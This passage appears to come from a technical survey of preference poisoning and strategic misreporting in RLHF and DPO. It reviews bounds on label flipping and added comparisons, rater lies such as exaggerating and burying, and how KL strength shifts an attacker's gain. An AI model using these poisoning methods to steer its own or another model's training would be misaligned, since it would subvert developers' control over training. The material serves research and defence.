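The reduction grows with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases, as the theory predicts. The method gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had about 3,060 training comparisons, fewer than the number of features in even the smallest model.

The effect on length is less consistent. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the standard errors under the original flips are 36 and 55 percentage points, so the apparent decreases could be noise. The effect fell by half for Phi-3.5-mini on the same dataset and grew for Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, both by far more than their standard errors. Neither change would happen if the two sets of labels produced identical models. The experiments trained the whole network, so the features did not stay fixed, and each comparison had a single label. Kusaka and colleagues ran the original attack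 only at 5%, so it is hard to know how much of the length effect would have remained if they had simply dropped some of its flips.

They also consider the worst case for a developer whose features adapt during training. If the network could reshape its features freely, only one equation would remain, and the minimum number of changed labels could fall much further. They regard this as too pessimistic, because real training might settle on a different model that fits the altered labels equally well.

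### Adding comparisons instead of changing them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add comparisons but not alter existing ones. The attacker knows everything about the environment and can construct a pair of responses with any difference in features. Without a KL penalty, the target policy must always give the same response to a given prompt, because training produces only policies of that kind. With the penalty, or under DPO, both the target and reference policies must be log-linear.

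Adding an answer shifts the reward model's gradient less than flipping one on the same pair. At the target model, a flip shifts the gradient by the full feature difference $d$, while an added answer shifts it by $(1-p)\,d$, where $p$ is the probability the target model assigns to that answer. If $p$ is 0.8, the added answer shifts the gradient a fifth as much as a flip.

This limits how much any one added comparison can do. If there are no other data and the developer penalizes the weights by $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, an added comparison whose reward gap at the target is $x$ offsets at most $x/(1+e^x)$ of the penalty's pull along the target direction. This expression, which also gave the gain from exaggeration with two responses, has a maximum of 0.278. A pair with a small gap carries little information, and the target model already assigns high probability to the result of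 a pair with a large gap. Reaching a target $\theta^\dagger$ exactly therefore takes at least $\lambda\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert^2/0.278$ additions, and Nika and colleagues prove that this number, rounded up, is enough. With $\lambda=1$ and a target of length 3, that is 33 additions.

With $\bar n$ existing comparisons and single-step tasks, their upper bound for RLHF with a KL penalty is

$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\,\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert}{0.278}\right\rceil .$$

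For the same target and a thousand existing comparisons, this bound allows about 21,600 additions, more than twenty times the original data, so it is a poor guide to how many an attack would need. The construction behind it adds identical comparisons, which pull the weights along a single line. They reach the target exactly only if the gradient of the existing data at the target lies on that line. Without a KL penalty, the upper bound grows with the number of prompt–response combinations and with the margin by which the target has to beat its alternatives.

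For DPO they also prove a lower bound:

$$2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\times0.278}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n ,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated squared distance from the target. When there are no existing data, they have an upper bound of the same form for a smaller tolerance. But each existing comparison lowers the bound by one. If $\lambda=1$, the target is 10 away from the reference and the tolerance is negligible, the first term is 360, and the bound is empty for any dataset larger than that. Nika and colleagues use it to compare the two methods and conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference. This conclusion, too, requires a distant target or a small dataset.

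Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker *needs* a number of additions proportional to the size of the dataset. But only the upper bounds grow in that proportion, and they give a number of additions that is sufficient but may not be necessary. The claim is still plausible, because if the existing raters disagree with the target at a steady rate, their combined influence against it grows with the dataset, while each addition has limited influence.

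### What an ordinary rater lacks

Kusaka and colleagues suggest that their lower bound can help a developer judge the risk of having an untrusted person label $k$ comparisons. Their attacker, however, sees the whole labelled dataset, knows the features and picks which labels to flip. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' work also knows the features and has the same free choice of labels. An ordinary rater lacks that knowledge and can change only their own answers.

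The bounds can rule out success by such a rater, but they can't show that the rater would succeed. If no $K$ flips anywhere in the data can reach a target, a rater with $K$ labels can't reach it either. But if some set of $K$ flips does reach it, those labels probably belong to many different people. On HH-RLHF, about 5,600 flips, or 3.5% of the dataset, are still needed even after the largest reduction. If each rater labeled 67 comparisons, the median in the collection from 3,603 annotators, that would take more than eighty raters who flipped every label and happened to receive exactly the right pairs.

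A rater with more modest aims doesn't need most of this knowledge. In the data set of 104 comparisons, a rater assigned ten pairs at random has about a one in three chance of getting at least one of the four where sources vary. They can make use of such a pair without seeing the other raters' answers, because after many pairs in which neither response cites a source, they can guess that the feature is rare and that their answer on this pair will count for more than usual.

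## One strategic labeler among many: the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but they study ordinary raters, each of whom wants the policy that suits them best.

In their model, $k$ raters each label $n$ pairs that the developer has fixed in advance. Rater $i$ values response $y$ to prompt $x$ at $\theta_i^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the vector $\theta_i^*$ holds the rater's weights on the features and has length at most $B$. An honest rater follows the random benchmark using these true weights, while a strategic rater misreports by using false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ for every pair. The developer wants to maximize *welfare*, the average of the raters' true payoffs.

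A rater can tell most of the lies described so far by answering from false weights. Doubling the true weights makes every answer more decisive, and as the weights grow, the rater approaches always choosing the preferred response. Burying is possible too if each response has a feature of its own, since a rater with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C can answer as if they were 2, 0 and 1. The model excludes only patterns of answers that no single set of weights would produce, such as exaggerating on one pair and answering an identical pair honestly.

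### Lies that pay when each rater has a separate fit

Kleine Buening and colleagues first examine two existing methods for learning from raters who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each rater's rewards cautiously and maximizes their sum. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the payoff of the worst-off rater. The proofs assume enough data to learn each rater's reported weights exactly and omit MaxMin-RLHF's KL penalty.

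Both counterexamples have two features and two responses, $a$ with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b$ with features $(\tfrac34,0)$. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and so prefers $b$. Rater 1 lies by reporting a dislike of the second feature, which only $a$ has.

| Weights | Reward of $a$ | Reward of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true: (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, reported: (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
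| Rater 2, first example: (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rater 2, second example: (½, ½) | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The first example uses Pessimistic Social Welfare. Under honest reports, $a$ has a total of 1 and $b$ has 0.75, so the policy produces $a$. The false report lowers $a$'s total to 0.5, and the policy switches to $b$. Rater 1's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the second example, MaxMin-RLHF compares the lowest reward that each response gives any rater. With honest reports, this minimum is 0.5 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so the policy again produces $a$. If rater 1 tells the same lie, that $a$ gives them a reward of 0, the minimum for $a$ falls to 0 and the policy produces $b$. This raises rater 1's true reward by 0.25.

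That calculation assumes the policy always gives the same response. If it can randomize between $a$ and $b$, the best mixture after the lie chooses $b$ with probability 4/7, which gives rater 1 a payoff of 0.64. Rater 1 can get the full 0.75 by reporting weights of (½, −1) instead. They then appear to get −0.25 from $a$ and 0.375 from $b$, so the method always produces $b$. This lie understates how much rater 1 likes their favourite, which benefits them because the rule helps whoever appears worst off.

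### One rater against ten

A lie can also do far more harm to the group than it does good for the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare with three features, the last of which nobody values. One rater has weights $(0,1,0)$, and each of the others has weights $(\tfrac{B}{k-1},0,0)$. The two responses are

$$\phi(a)=\big(\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2},\,0,\,0\big),\qquad \phi(b)=\big(0,\ \varepsilon,\ \sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

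where $L$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have and $\varepsilon$ is small. The first rater gets a small benefit from $b$ and nothing from $a$. Their lie is to report weights of $(0,0,B)$, as if they cared only about the third feature, which makes up almost all of $b$.

Take eleven raters, with $B=10$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Everyone's true weights then have length 1.

| Response | Ten other raters together | Strategic rater | Total |
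|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9.90 | 0 | 9.90 |
| $b$, true rewards | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $b$, as reported | 0 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

The lie gives $b$ the higher reported total. The policy switches from $a$ to $b$, and the raters' combined true payoff falls by 99%. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes. (The proof uses totals. The average, which is how the paper defines welfare, is a eleventh of each figure, and the proportional loss is the same.)

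Two features of this example limit how far it applies to real raters. The liar gains only $\varepsilon$, so the cases closest to total loss require a rater who will lie for almost no gain. The example also requires a method that accepts reported weights ten times as long as anyone's true weights. If the method capped their length at 1, the strategic rater could add at most 1 to $b$'s total, and $a$ would win easily.

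### What carries over to a pooled fit

Both methods learn each rater's rewards separately before combining them, which requires a record of who gave which answer. A pooled fit doesn't identify the worst-off rater, so nobody gains by looking badly off, but the first counterexample still works. Suppose two raters each supply half the comparisons of $a$ and $b$. Rater 1 honestly chooses $b$ 56% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 38% of the time, so $b$ wins 47% of the comparisons. If rater 1 answers from the false weights instead, they choose $b$ 68% of the time and $b$ wins 53% of the comparisons.

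The example with eleven raters shows where the two designs differ. Suppose each rater supplies an equal share of the comparisons of $a$ and $b$. The table gives $a$'s reward minus $b$'s, calculated in two ways, for several rates at which the strategic rater chooses $b$.

| Strategic rater's rate of choosing $b$ | Average of separately fitted gaps | Gap in a pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (honest) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
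| 95% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 99.995% | −0.005 | 0.68 |

When each rater is fitted separately, the fitted gap is the log-odds of that rater's answers. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the rater gains influence with each step toward certainty. In a pooled fit, choosing $b$ 99.995% of the time instead of 95% adds only a few wins for $b$. Even if the rater always chose $b$, they would need to supply 31% of the comparisons to put it first, and they supply 9%.

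A rater who labels ten times as many pairs as anyone else gains influence under a pooled fit. Under separate fits, the extra comparisons make the estimate of that rater's weights more precise but give the rater no more influence.

Raters who don't care about a feature also matter more in a pooled fit. Under separate fits, their weight on it is zero, so they add nothing to the sum to offset one rater's exaggeration. On pairs that differ only in that feature, they choose at random, and in a pooled fit these random choices dilute the strategic rater's answers. If one of eleven equal raters always chooses the response with more of the third feature and the other ten choose at random, that response has a win rate of 6/11. If the responses differ by 1 in the feature, its pooled weight is $\log(6/5)\approx0.18$, whereas the average of the separate weights in the example is 0.91.

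This protection depends on which pairs the developer chooses. If the responses differ by only 0.1 in the third feature, the pooled model has to fit the same win rate with a tenth of the difference, and its weight on that feature becomes 1.82. Suppose other pairs differ by 1 in the first feature, and the strategic rater answers those honestly, which for them means at random. The weight on the first feature is then 0.90, so $b$ has a learned reward of at least 1.81 and $a$ has 0.89. An unpenalized policy would produce $b$, and the raters would lose 99% of their combined payoff, as they did under separate fits.

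A rater's share of the data therefore limits how many wins they can add, but not how large a weight those wins produce. If nobody else labels pairs in which the third feature varies, their share doesn't limit the number of wins either.

### What governs the gain under a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The proof relies on specially constructed preferences. In one example, the method always follows one rater, whose favourite is worthless to everyone else. The bound therefore isn't an estimate of how much welfare a typical group would lose.

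Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits each rater's weights by maximum likelihood and puts a confidence region around them. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians the regions allow.

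If the method recovered every rater's reported weights exactly, no rater would gain by lying. Only the sign of each feature's median weight would matter, because the policy would supply as much as possible of a feature with a positive median and as little as possible of one with a negative median. If a rater likes a feature and its median is positive, the rater already has what they want. If the median is negative, reporting a larger positive weight would not change it, and reporting a negative weight could only lower it.

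This argument depends on the assumption about the policy. If three raters have weights of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (2, 0.5), the median weights are 0.9 and 0.5. These give the responses $a$ and $b$ from the first counterexample rewards of 0.70 and 0.675. The first rater prefers $b$ and can make it win by reporting a first weight of 1.5 instead of 0.9, which raises the first median to 1.5. Exaggeration works here because no policy can supply more of the first feature without losing some of the second.

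Even when the assumption holds, the method estimates weights from a limited number of choices, which still gives raters a reason to exaggerate, though a smaller one. Suppose the feature is whether a response cites sources, and a policy can cite them at any rate from 0 to 1. Three raters have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and −2 on this feature. The method has precise estimates of the last two weights but only 100 answers from the first rater, on pairs that differ only in sources. The standard error of that rater's estimated weight is about 0.2, so the range within two standard errors of the true value is −0.3 to 0.5.

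The median could therefore be negative, so the cautious policy cites no sources. If the first rater exaggerates enough to move their whole range above 0.5, the median becomes 0.5 and the policy always cites sources. The rater gains 0.1. With 10,000 answers, the range would run from 0.06 to 0.14, and honest answers would also lead the policy to always cite sources.

Caution can suppress a true weight of up to about two standard errors, so a rater can gain at most roughly 0.4 this way with 100 answers and 0.04 with 10,000. In the appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggerating without changing the sign can't make the group worse off. But in the example, the raters' combined payoff falls from 0 to −1.4. A median doesn't account for how strongly the third rater dislikes sources.

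Their general bound on the gain has the same dependence on the amount of data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more than

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For fixed $d$ and $\kappa_i$, four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The constant also grows with the range of possible rewards, because it includes the factor $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$. This is about 5 when $LB=1$ and 150 when $LB=5$. Raters with very strong preferences answer almost the same way every time, so each answer reveals little about how strong those preferences are.

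### Why covering the best policy is not enough

The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's pairs cover the policies that training might produce. Let $z_\pi$ be the average features of policy $\pi$'s responses, and let $x_{ij}$ be the feature difference in the rater's $j$-th pair. Then

$$\kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,z_\pi},\qquad \Sigma_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top .$$

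The square root is large when a policy relies on features that seldom vary in the rater's pairs. The coefficient depends only on the pairs, so a rater can't change it by lying.

Suppose a policy can set two features, detail and sources, each anywhere from 0 to 1. If half of a rater's pairs differ by 1 in detail and the other half by 1 in sources, $\kappa_i$ is 2. If only 1% of the pairs differ in sources and the rest differ in detail, $\kappa_i$ rises to about 10, and the rater would have to label 25 times as many pairs to get the same bound.

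Guarantees about the quality of a trained policy usually require good coverage of only the best policy. A cautious method avoids policies with uncertain value, so this uncertainty does no harm as long as the method can identify the best policy. Suppose the best policy in the example gives full detail and no sources. The rater whose pairs seldom vary in sources still covers that policy well, with a value of 1.0 inside the maximum.

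A rater's reason to lie can depend on other policies, because strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other raters report. If the others split evenly on sources, this rater decides the median, and a policy that cites sources becomes possible. The method has little evidence about the rater's weight on sources, so the rater may gain by exaggerating it. The value of a policy with both features, which is 10, limits the gain.

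Kleine Buening and colleagues call this use of the maximum arguably coarse. They add that a weaker guarantee, that nobody gains by lying *when everyone else is honest*, requires the rater's pairs to cover only the policy that honest reports produce. A developer who chooses pairs to cover that expected policy is protected against a lone strategic rater, but the guarantee weakens once others also misreport.

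The bound is too loose to be useful for the kind of data described earlier. With 67 comparisons per rater and 3,000 features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 6.7 before multiplying by $\kappa_i$ or the constant, but if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no lie could gain more than 2. The theory also does not show how much raters would gain by lying on real data. The paper's March 2025 version has no experiments, and its NeurIPS 2025 abstract mentions none. Under the theory, a developer who wanted to use a median instead of paying for truthful reports would need a record of who gave each answer and enough varied pairs from each person to estimate their preferences separately.

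## How the strength of KL regularization changes the gain

A misreport changes the learned rewards, but the rater's gain depends on what the trained policy produces. The KL coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly the rewards affect the policy, because training weights each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, but this increases the gain from misreporting only for some raters.

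### The covariance rule

Suppose a misreport shifts the learned reward of each response $k$ by a small amount $\delta_k$. The log of that response's probability is $\log\pi_{\text{ref},k}+r_k/\beta$ minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first part rises by $\delta_k/\beta$, and the constant rises by the policy's average of these shifts, so

$$\Delta\pi_k\approx\frac{\pi_k}{\beta}\big(\delta_k-\bar\delta\big),\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_j\pi_j\delta_j .$$

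Multiplying by the rater's true values $v_k$ and adding up gives the change in payoff:

$$\Delta U\approx\frac1\beta\sum_k\pi_k\,v_k\,(\delta_k-\bar\delta)=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(v,\delta).$$

This is the earlier formula for the value of one changed answer, written as a covariance. A misreport benefits the rater if, among the responses the policy currently produces, it raises the rewards of those the rater values more.

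With two responses, the covariance is $\pi_A\pi_B\,g\,\Delta$, where $g$ is the rater's true gap between them and $\Delta$ is the change in the learned gap. Lowering $\beta$ increases the factor $1/\beta$, but it also shifts the policy toward the response with the higher learned reward, which shrinks $\pi_A\pi_B$. When the policy already picks one response almost every time, the second effect is larger because $\pi_A\pi_B$ falls exponentially in $1/\beta$.

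The rule is accurate only when the shifts are small compared with $\beta$. For larger ones there is an exact version:

$$\Delta U=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(v,\,e^{\delta/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]}.$$

### Two responses at different strengths

The table shows how much A's probability rises when the earlier rater, whose true gap is 1, always chooses A instead of choosing at random with honest probabilities. The other raters choose A 40% of the time, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. Because the true gap is 1, this increase is also the rater's gain in payoff.

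| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of 10% | Share of 20% | Share of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.485 | 0.211 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.9997 | 0.000002 |

In the first two rows, the gain grows roughly in proportion to the rater's share. In the last row, only the rater with a 20% share gains much. That share is between the two thresholds found earlier, 16.7% for an exaggerating rater and 30.2% for an honest one, so exaggerating changes which response has the higher learned reward. A policy trained with $\beta=0.01$ produces the response with the higher learned reward almost every time. With a 10% share, the rater's preferred response has the lower learned reward even if they exaggerate, while with a 40% share it has the higher one even if they report honestly.

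Weakening the KL penalty at first increases the gain for the rater with 10%. The gain peaks at 0.114 when $\beta$ is about 0.14, then falls sharply as the probability of B approaches 1.

The covariance rule predicts a gain of 0.0267 for this rater at $\beta=1$, where the true gain is 0.0269. At $\beta=0.1$ it predicts 0.065, which is too low because A's probability grows faster as it rises from near zero. For the rater with 20% at $\beta=0.01$, it predicts 0.00003 when the true gain is almost 1, so someone using the rule to screen for influential raters would miss the most influential one.

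Halpern and colleagues warn that sharp optimization can magnify errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted. That is true near an even split, but the effect reverses elsewhere. With an even reference policy, a win rate of $p$ gives A the probability

$$F_\beta(p)=\frac{p^{1/\beta}}{p^{1/\beta}+(1-p)^{1/\beta}},$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, whatever $\beta$ is. Averaged over all win rates, an extra percentage point for A therefore always adds one percentage point to its probability. Changing $\beta$ only changes where the effect is concentrated. At $\beta=0.1$, an extra point is worth ten points of probability when the pair is evenly split and practically nothing when A already wins 90% of the time. At $\beta=10$, it is worth a tenth of a point at an even split and 2.4 points when A wins 99% of the time.

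How much weaker regularization raises a rater's expected gain from exaggerating thus depends on what they know about the other raters' rate $q$. If the rater whose own rate is 10% thinks every $q$ from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected gain is 0.027 at $\beta=1$ and only slightly more, 0.030, as $\beta$ approaches zero. If they know that $q$ lies between 20% and 60%, the expected gain as $\beta$ approaches zero rises to 0.075, while the gain at $\beta=1$ stays at 0.027.

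### When burying backfires

In the earlier close race, the other raters choose A over B 48% of the time and either one over C 80% of the time. A rater who makes 2% of the comparisons for each pair can put A first by burying B, that is, by choosing C over B. Suppose this rater values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the reference policy produces all three equally often.

| $\beta$ | A's probability, honest → burying | C's probability, honest → burying | Change in payoff |
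|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 → 0.530 | 0 → 0 | +0.239 |
| 0.1 | 0.428 → 0.503 | 0 → 0 | +0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 → 0.484 | 0.029 → 0.033 | +0.005 |
| 1 | 0.439 → 0.443 | 0.109 → 0.115 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.398 → 0.399 | 0.198 → 0.203 | −0.002 |

The lie takes a win from B and gives it to C. With C's reward fixed at zero, B's reward falls from 1.426 to 1.349, and A's falls from 1.397 to 1.350, even though A has as many wins as before. A's reward is now higher than B's, but both are closer to C's.

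At small $\beta$ the policy never produces C, so only the order of A and B matters. At $\beta=1$ the honest policy produces C 11% of the time and gives the rater a payoff of 0.665. B is worth less than this to the rater, so lowering B's learned reward contributes +0.006 in the covariance rule, while lowering A's contributes −0.007, for a small net loss. The lie breaks even at a $\beta$ of about 0.8. A rater who valued B as little as C would still gain 0.004 at $\beta=1$, because shifting probability from B to C wouldn't reduce their payoff.

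The earlier analysis of burying assumed no KL penalty, and this example suggests that its advice to raters doesn't hold when the developer uses a strong one. But the loss from burying is tiny, so a developer who chose $\beta=1$ to discourage it would be relying on the rater to notice a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the benefit of lying.

### Where the reference policy starts

An uneven reference policy moves the point at which a rater has the most influence. A becomes more likely than B if

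$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}>-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)},$$

so the reference policy's own preference counts in proportion to $\beta$, as if it added support to the response it favours. At $\beta=0.1$, the rater who always chooses A makes it the likelier response with the following shares.

| Reference probability of A | Share needed to make A likelier ($\beta=0.1$) | Gain from exaggerating with a 10% share |
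|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.8% | 0.014 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.104 |
| 90% | 7.5% | 0.265 |

The rater with 10% of the data gains much more when the reference policy already favors A, because this nearly cancels the other raters' preference for B. At $\beta=0.01$ the reference policy hardly matters, and even one that produces A 90% of the time lowers the threshold only from 16.7% to 15.8%. At $\beta=1$ the same reference policy has such a strong effect that honest reporting already leads to A 87% of the time, and exaggeration adds only 0.012.

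Whether burying B helps the rater depends on how often the reference policy produces C, the disliked response. If it produces C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the rater gains 0.004 from burying B at $\beta=1$ instead of losing 0.001. If it produces C 80% of the time, the rater loses 0.010. A rater can therefore safely promote a response that breaks off halfway only if the reference policy rarely produces such responses.

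### Groups that submit whole reward models

A rater who misreports comparisons can't lower B without raising something else. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who can misreport more precisely because they submit reward models directly. Groups such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals share the cost of fine-tuning one language model, and each reports its reward model and number of members. The provider chooses the policy that maximizes the groups' total reported value, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. KL divergence is one of several penalties the paper considers.

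Each submitted reward model must be non-negative, and its rewards must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1. Without this rule, a group could scale up its rewards without limit. The results also assume that the trained policy gives every response a positive probability.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers a group whose least-liked response has a positive reward. If the group isn't indifferent among all responses, it can gain by reporting a lower reward for that response, whatever the other groups report. When rewards must add up to 1, it also raises its favourite's reported reward by the same amount. The group gains because the probabilities of the remaining responses all move in the same direction. If they fall, all the lost probability goes to the group's favourite, and if they rise, all the added probability comes from the response it likes least.

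A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't use that lie. Theorem 4.3 deals with this case through a function $t$, which has a complicated form in general. For a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, it reduces to

$$t(y)=\frac{v(y)-U}{\beta}.$$

This is the covariance rule for a change to one response, up to a factor of that response's probability. A group gains by overstating the value of any response worth more to it than its current payoff and understating the value of any worth less.

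According to the short statement of the theorem, honesty is not optimal if $t$ is nonzero for some response. The detailed version in the appendix adds conditions, including that the response's reward must be strictly between 0 and 1 when the maximum reward is 1. A group that gives every response either 0 or 1 cannot exaggerate its rewards any further, so honesty is its best report (leaving aside lies about its size) even though $t$ is nonzero.

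The covariance rule also implies that a group's best lie is to report 1 for everything worth more than the payoff it ends up with and 0 for everything worth less. Suppose the other groups are indifferent, $\beta=1$, and a one-member group values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0. With a uniform reference policy, honest reporting gives the group a payoff of 0.660. B is worth less than that, and reporting it as 0 raises the payoff to 0.682. If the reference policy instead produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, honest reporting gives only 0.286. B is now worth more than the payoff, and reporting it as 1 raises the payoff to 0.303.

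At $\beta=1$, lowering B helped this group, while burying B hurt the rater with the same tastes. The group can reduce B's reward without changing A's lead over C, but the rater can't, because burying B means reporting that C beat B.

Sun and colleagues tested two lies with the language model Llama-2 7B. In the first task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. The groups had 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3 members. To reduce training, Sun and colleagues trained a model on each reward separately, blended the models' weights in different proportions, and picked the best blend.

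In the first lie, a group overstated its size. In the second, it exaggerated how far its reward model differed from the other group's, which requires knowing what the other group wants. Both lies raised the lying group's payoff. Further simulations, based on scores from earlier published work, give exact figures for the first lie. They used three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and the first group overstated its size. A group's payoff is the total over its true members.

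| Size overstated by a factor of | Sizes 3, 2, 1: group's payoff | All groups' welfare | Sizes 4, 5, 3: group's payoff | All groups' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2.66 | 3.08 | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.54 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the second case, overstating by half gains the group nothing, but doubling the overstatement more than triples its payoff and reduces total welfare by a third. This looks like the jump that a pivotal rater causes at small $\beta$, but some of it arises because the trainer chooses from a short list of candidate models, so its choice can't change gradually. The experiments vary the groups' sizes and reports but not the KL coefficient, so they confirm that lying benefits the group under a KL penalty but don't show how the gain depends on the penalty's strength.

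Under their remedy, the provider charges each group for the welfare the others lose because of it. The charge is the welfare the other groups would have had, net of the KL penalty, if the provider had trained without this group, minus their welfare under the actual policy. A group's payoff after the charge then equals total welfare minus an amount it can't influence, so it does best when the provider maximizes welfare using its true preferences. In the second case above, doubling the reported size would lower the group's payoff after the charge from 0.43 to −1.83, a drop of 2.26, which equals the drop in total welfare.

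Calculating the bills takes one extra training run per group, though Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. The scheme suits hospitals that are buying a service, but it is harder to see it working for crowdworkers, who expect the developer to pay them. Sun and colleagues leave for future work the case in which groups supply only comparisons.

### A bound that seems to favour weak regularization

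On a quick reading, one published result seems to imply the opposite, that weak KL regularization protects the developer. Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular target policy must flip at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ labels, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the unaltered loss at the target (see the discussion of linear models). They remark that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips.

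The difficulty is that $g^\dagger$ doesn't stay fixed when $\beta$ changes. Their loss is the usual DPO loss plus a *ridge* penalty, $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, which pulls the policy's parameters toward those of the reference. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the distance from the reference parameters to the target's. Working out the gradient and dividing it by $2\beta$ gives

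$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}=\frac12\,\Big\lVert\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\Delta\theta-\sum_i\sigma(-o_i\beta\,\Delta\theta\cdot d_i)\,o_i d_i\Big\rVert .$$

The labels' part of the gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so that factor cancels. In the sum, $\beta$ then appears only inside $\sigma$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Only the ridge term grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

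An invented example with one pair, A and B, separates the two effects. A has won 40 of 100 comparisons against B, the reference policy produces each equally often, and their feature difference is 1. The attacker wants the policy to produce A at least 90% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Win rate A needs without a ridge | Flips without a ridge | Flips with a ridge ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50 | 53 |
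| 0.1 | 55.5% | 16 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 11 | Impossible |

Without the ridge, the attacker needs fewer flips when KL regularization is weaker. The target policy is the same in every row, but at small $\beta$ a slight majority for A is enough to produce it. As $\beta$ shrinks, the number of flips levels off at about ten, the number needed to split the pair's comparisons evenly.

With the ridge, the target cannot be reached at $\beta=0.01$, because it would take more than 230 flips and only 60 comparisons favour B. Even if A won all 100 comparisons, the policy would produce A only 62% of the time. The ridge penalizes gaps in learned reward with a weight of $\lambda/\beta^2$, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.01 with $\lambda$ fixed makes the penalty 10,000 times stronger. The protection against misreporting comes from the ridge, which limits the influence of honest raters just as much.

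The theorem is correct for the loss it describes. It gives no reason to lower $\beta$ in ordinary DPO, which has no ridge term.

### When every label agrees

Even with a large $\beta$, the KL penalty has no effect when every label on a pair agrees, as the case of a sole rater showed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this argument in October 2023 and added that unanimous labels need not reflect a strong preference. If 80% of people would choose A, five labels on the pair will all be the same about a third of the time.

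Suppose a single rater with a true gap of 1 between A and B labels the pair many times, and the reference policy produces each equally often. The table shows how often the trained policy produces A under DPO and under IPO, which uses win rates instead of log-odds.

| $\beta$ | DPO, honest | DPO, always A | IPO, honest | IPO, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.558 | 0.622 |
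| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.993 |

Under DPO, a stronger KL penalty makes exaggeration more profitable. The gain is practically zero at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.475 at $\beta=10$. The penalty limits how far an honest rater can shift the policy, but it doesn't limit a rater who exaggerates, because exaggerated reports make the fitted reward gap infinite. A developer who raises $\beta$ out of caution therefore increases a sole rater's incentive to exaggerate, unless early stopping or a penalty on the rewards keeps the gap finite.

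Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which treat a small change near certainty like a large one near the middle. Raising a win rate from 95% to 96.6% widens the reward gap as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives IPO's policy in closed form:

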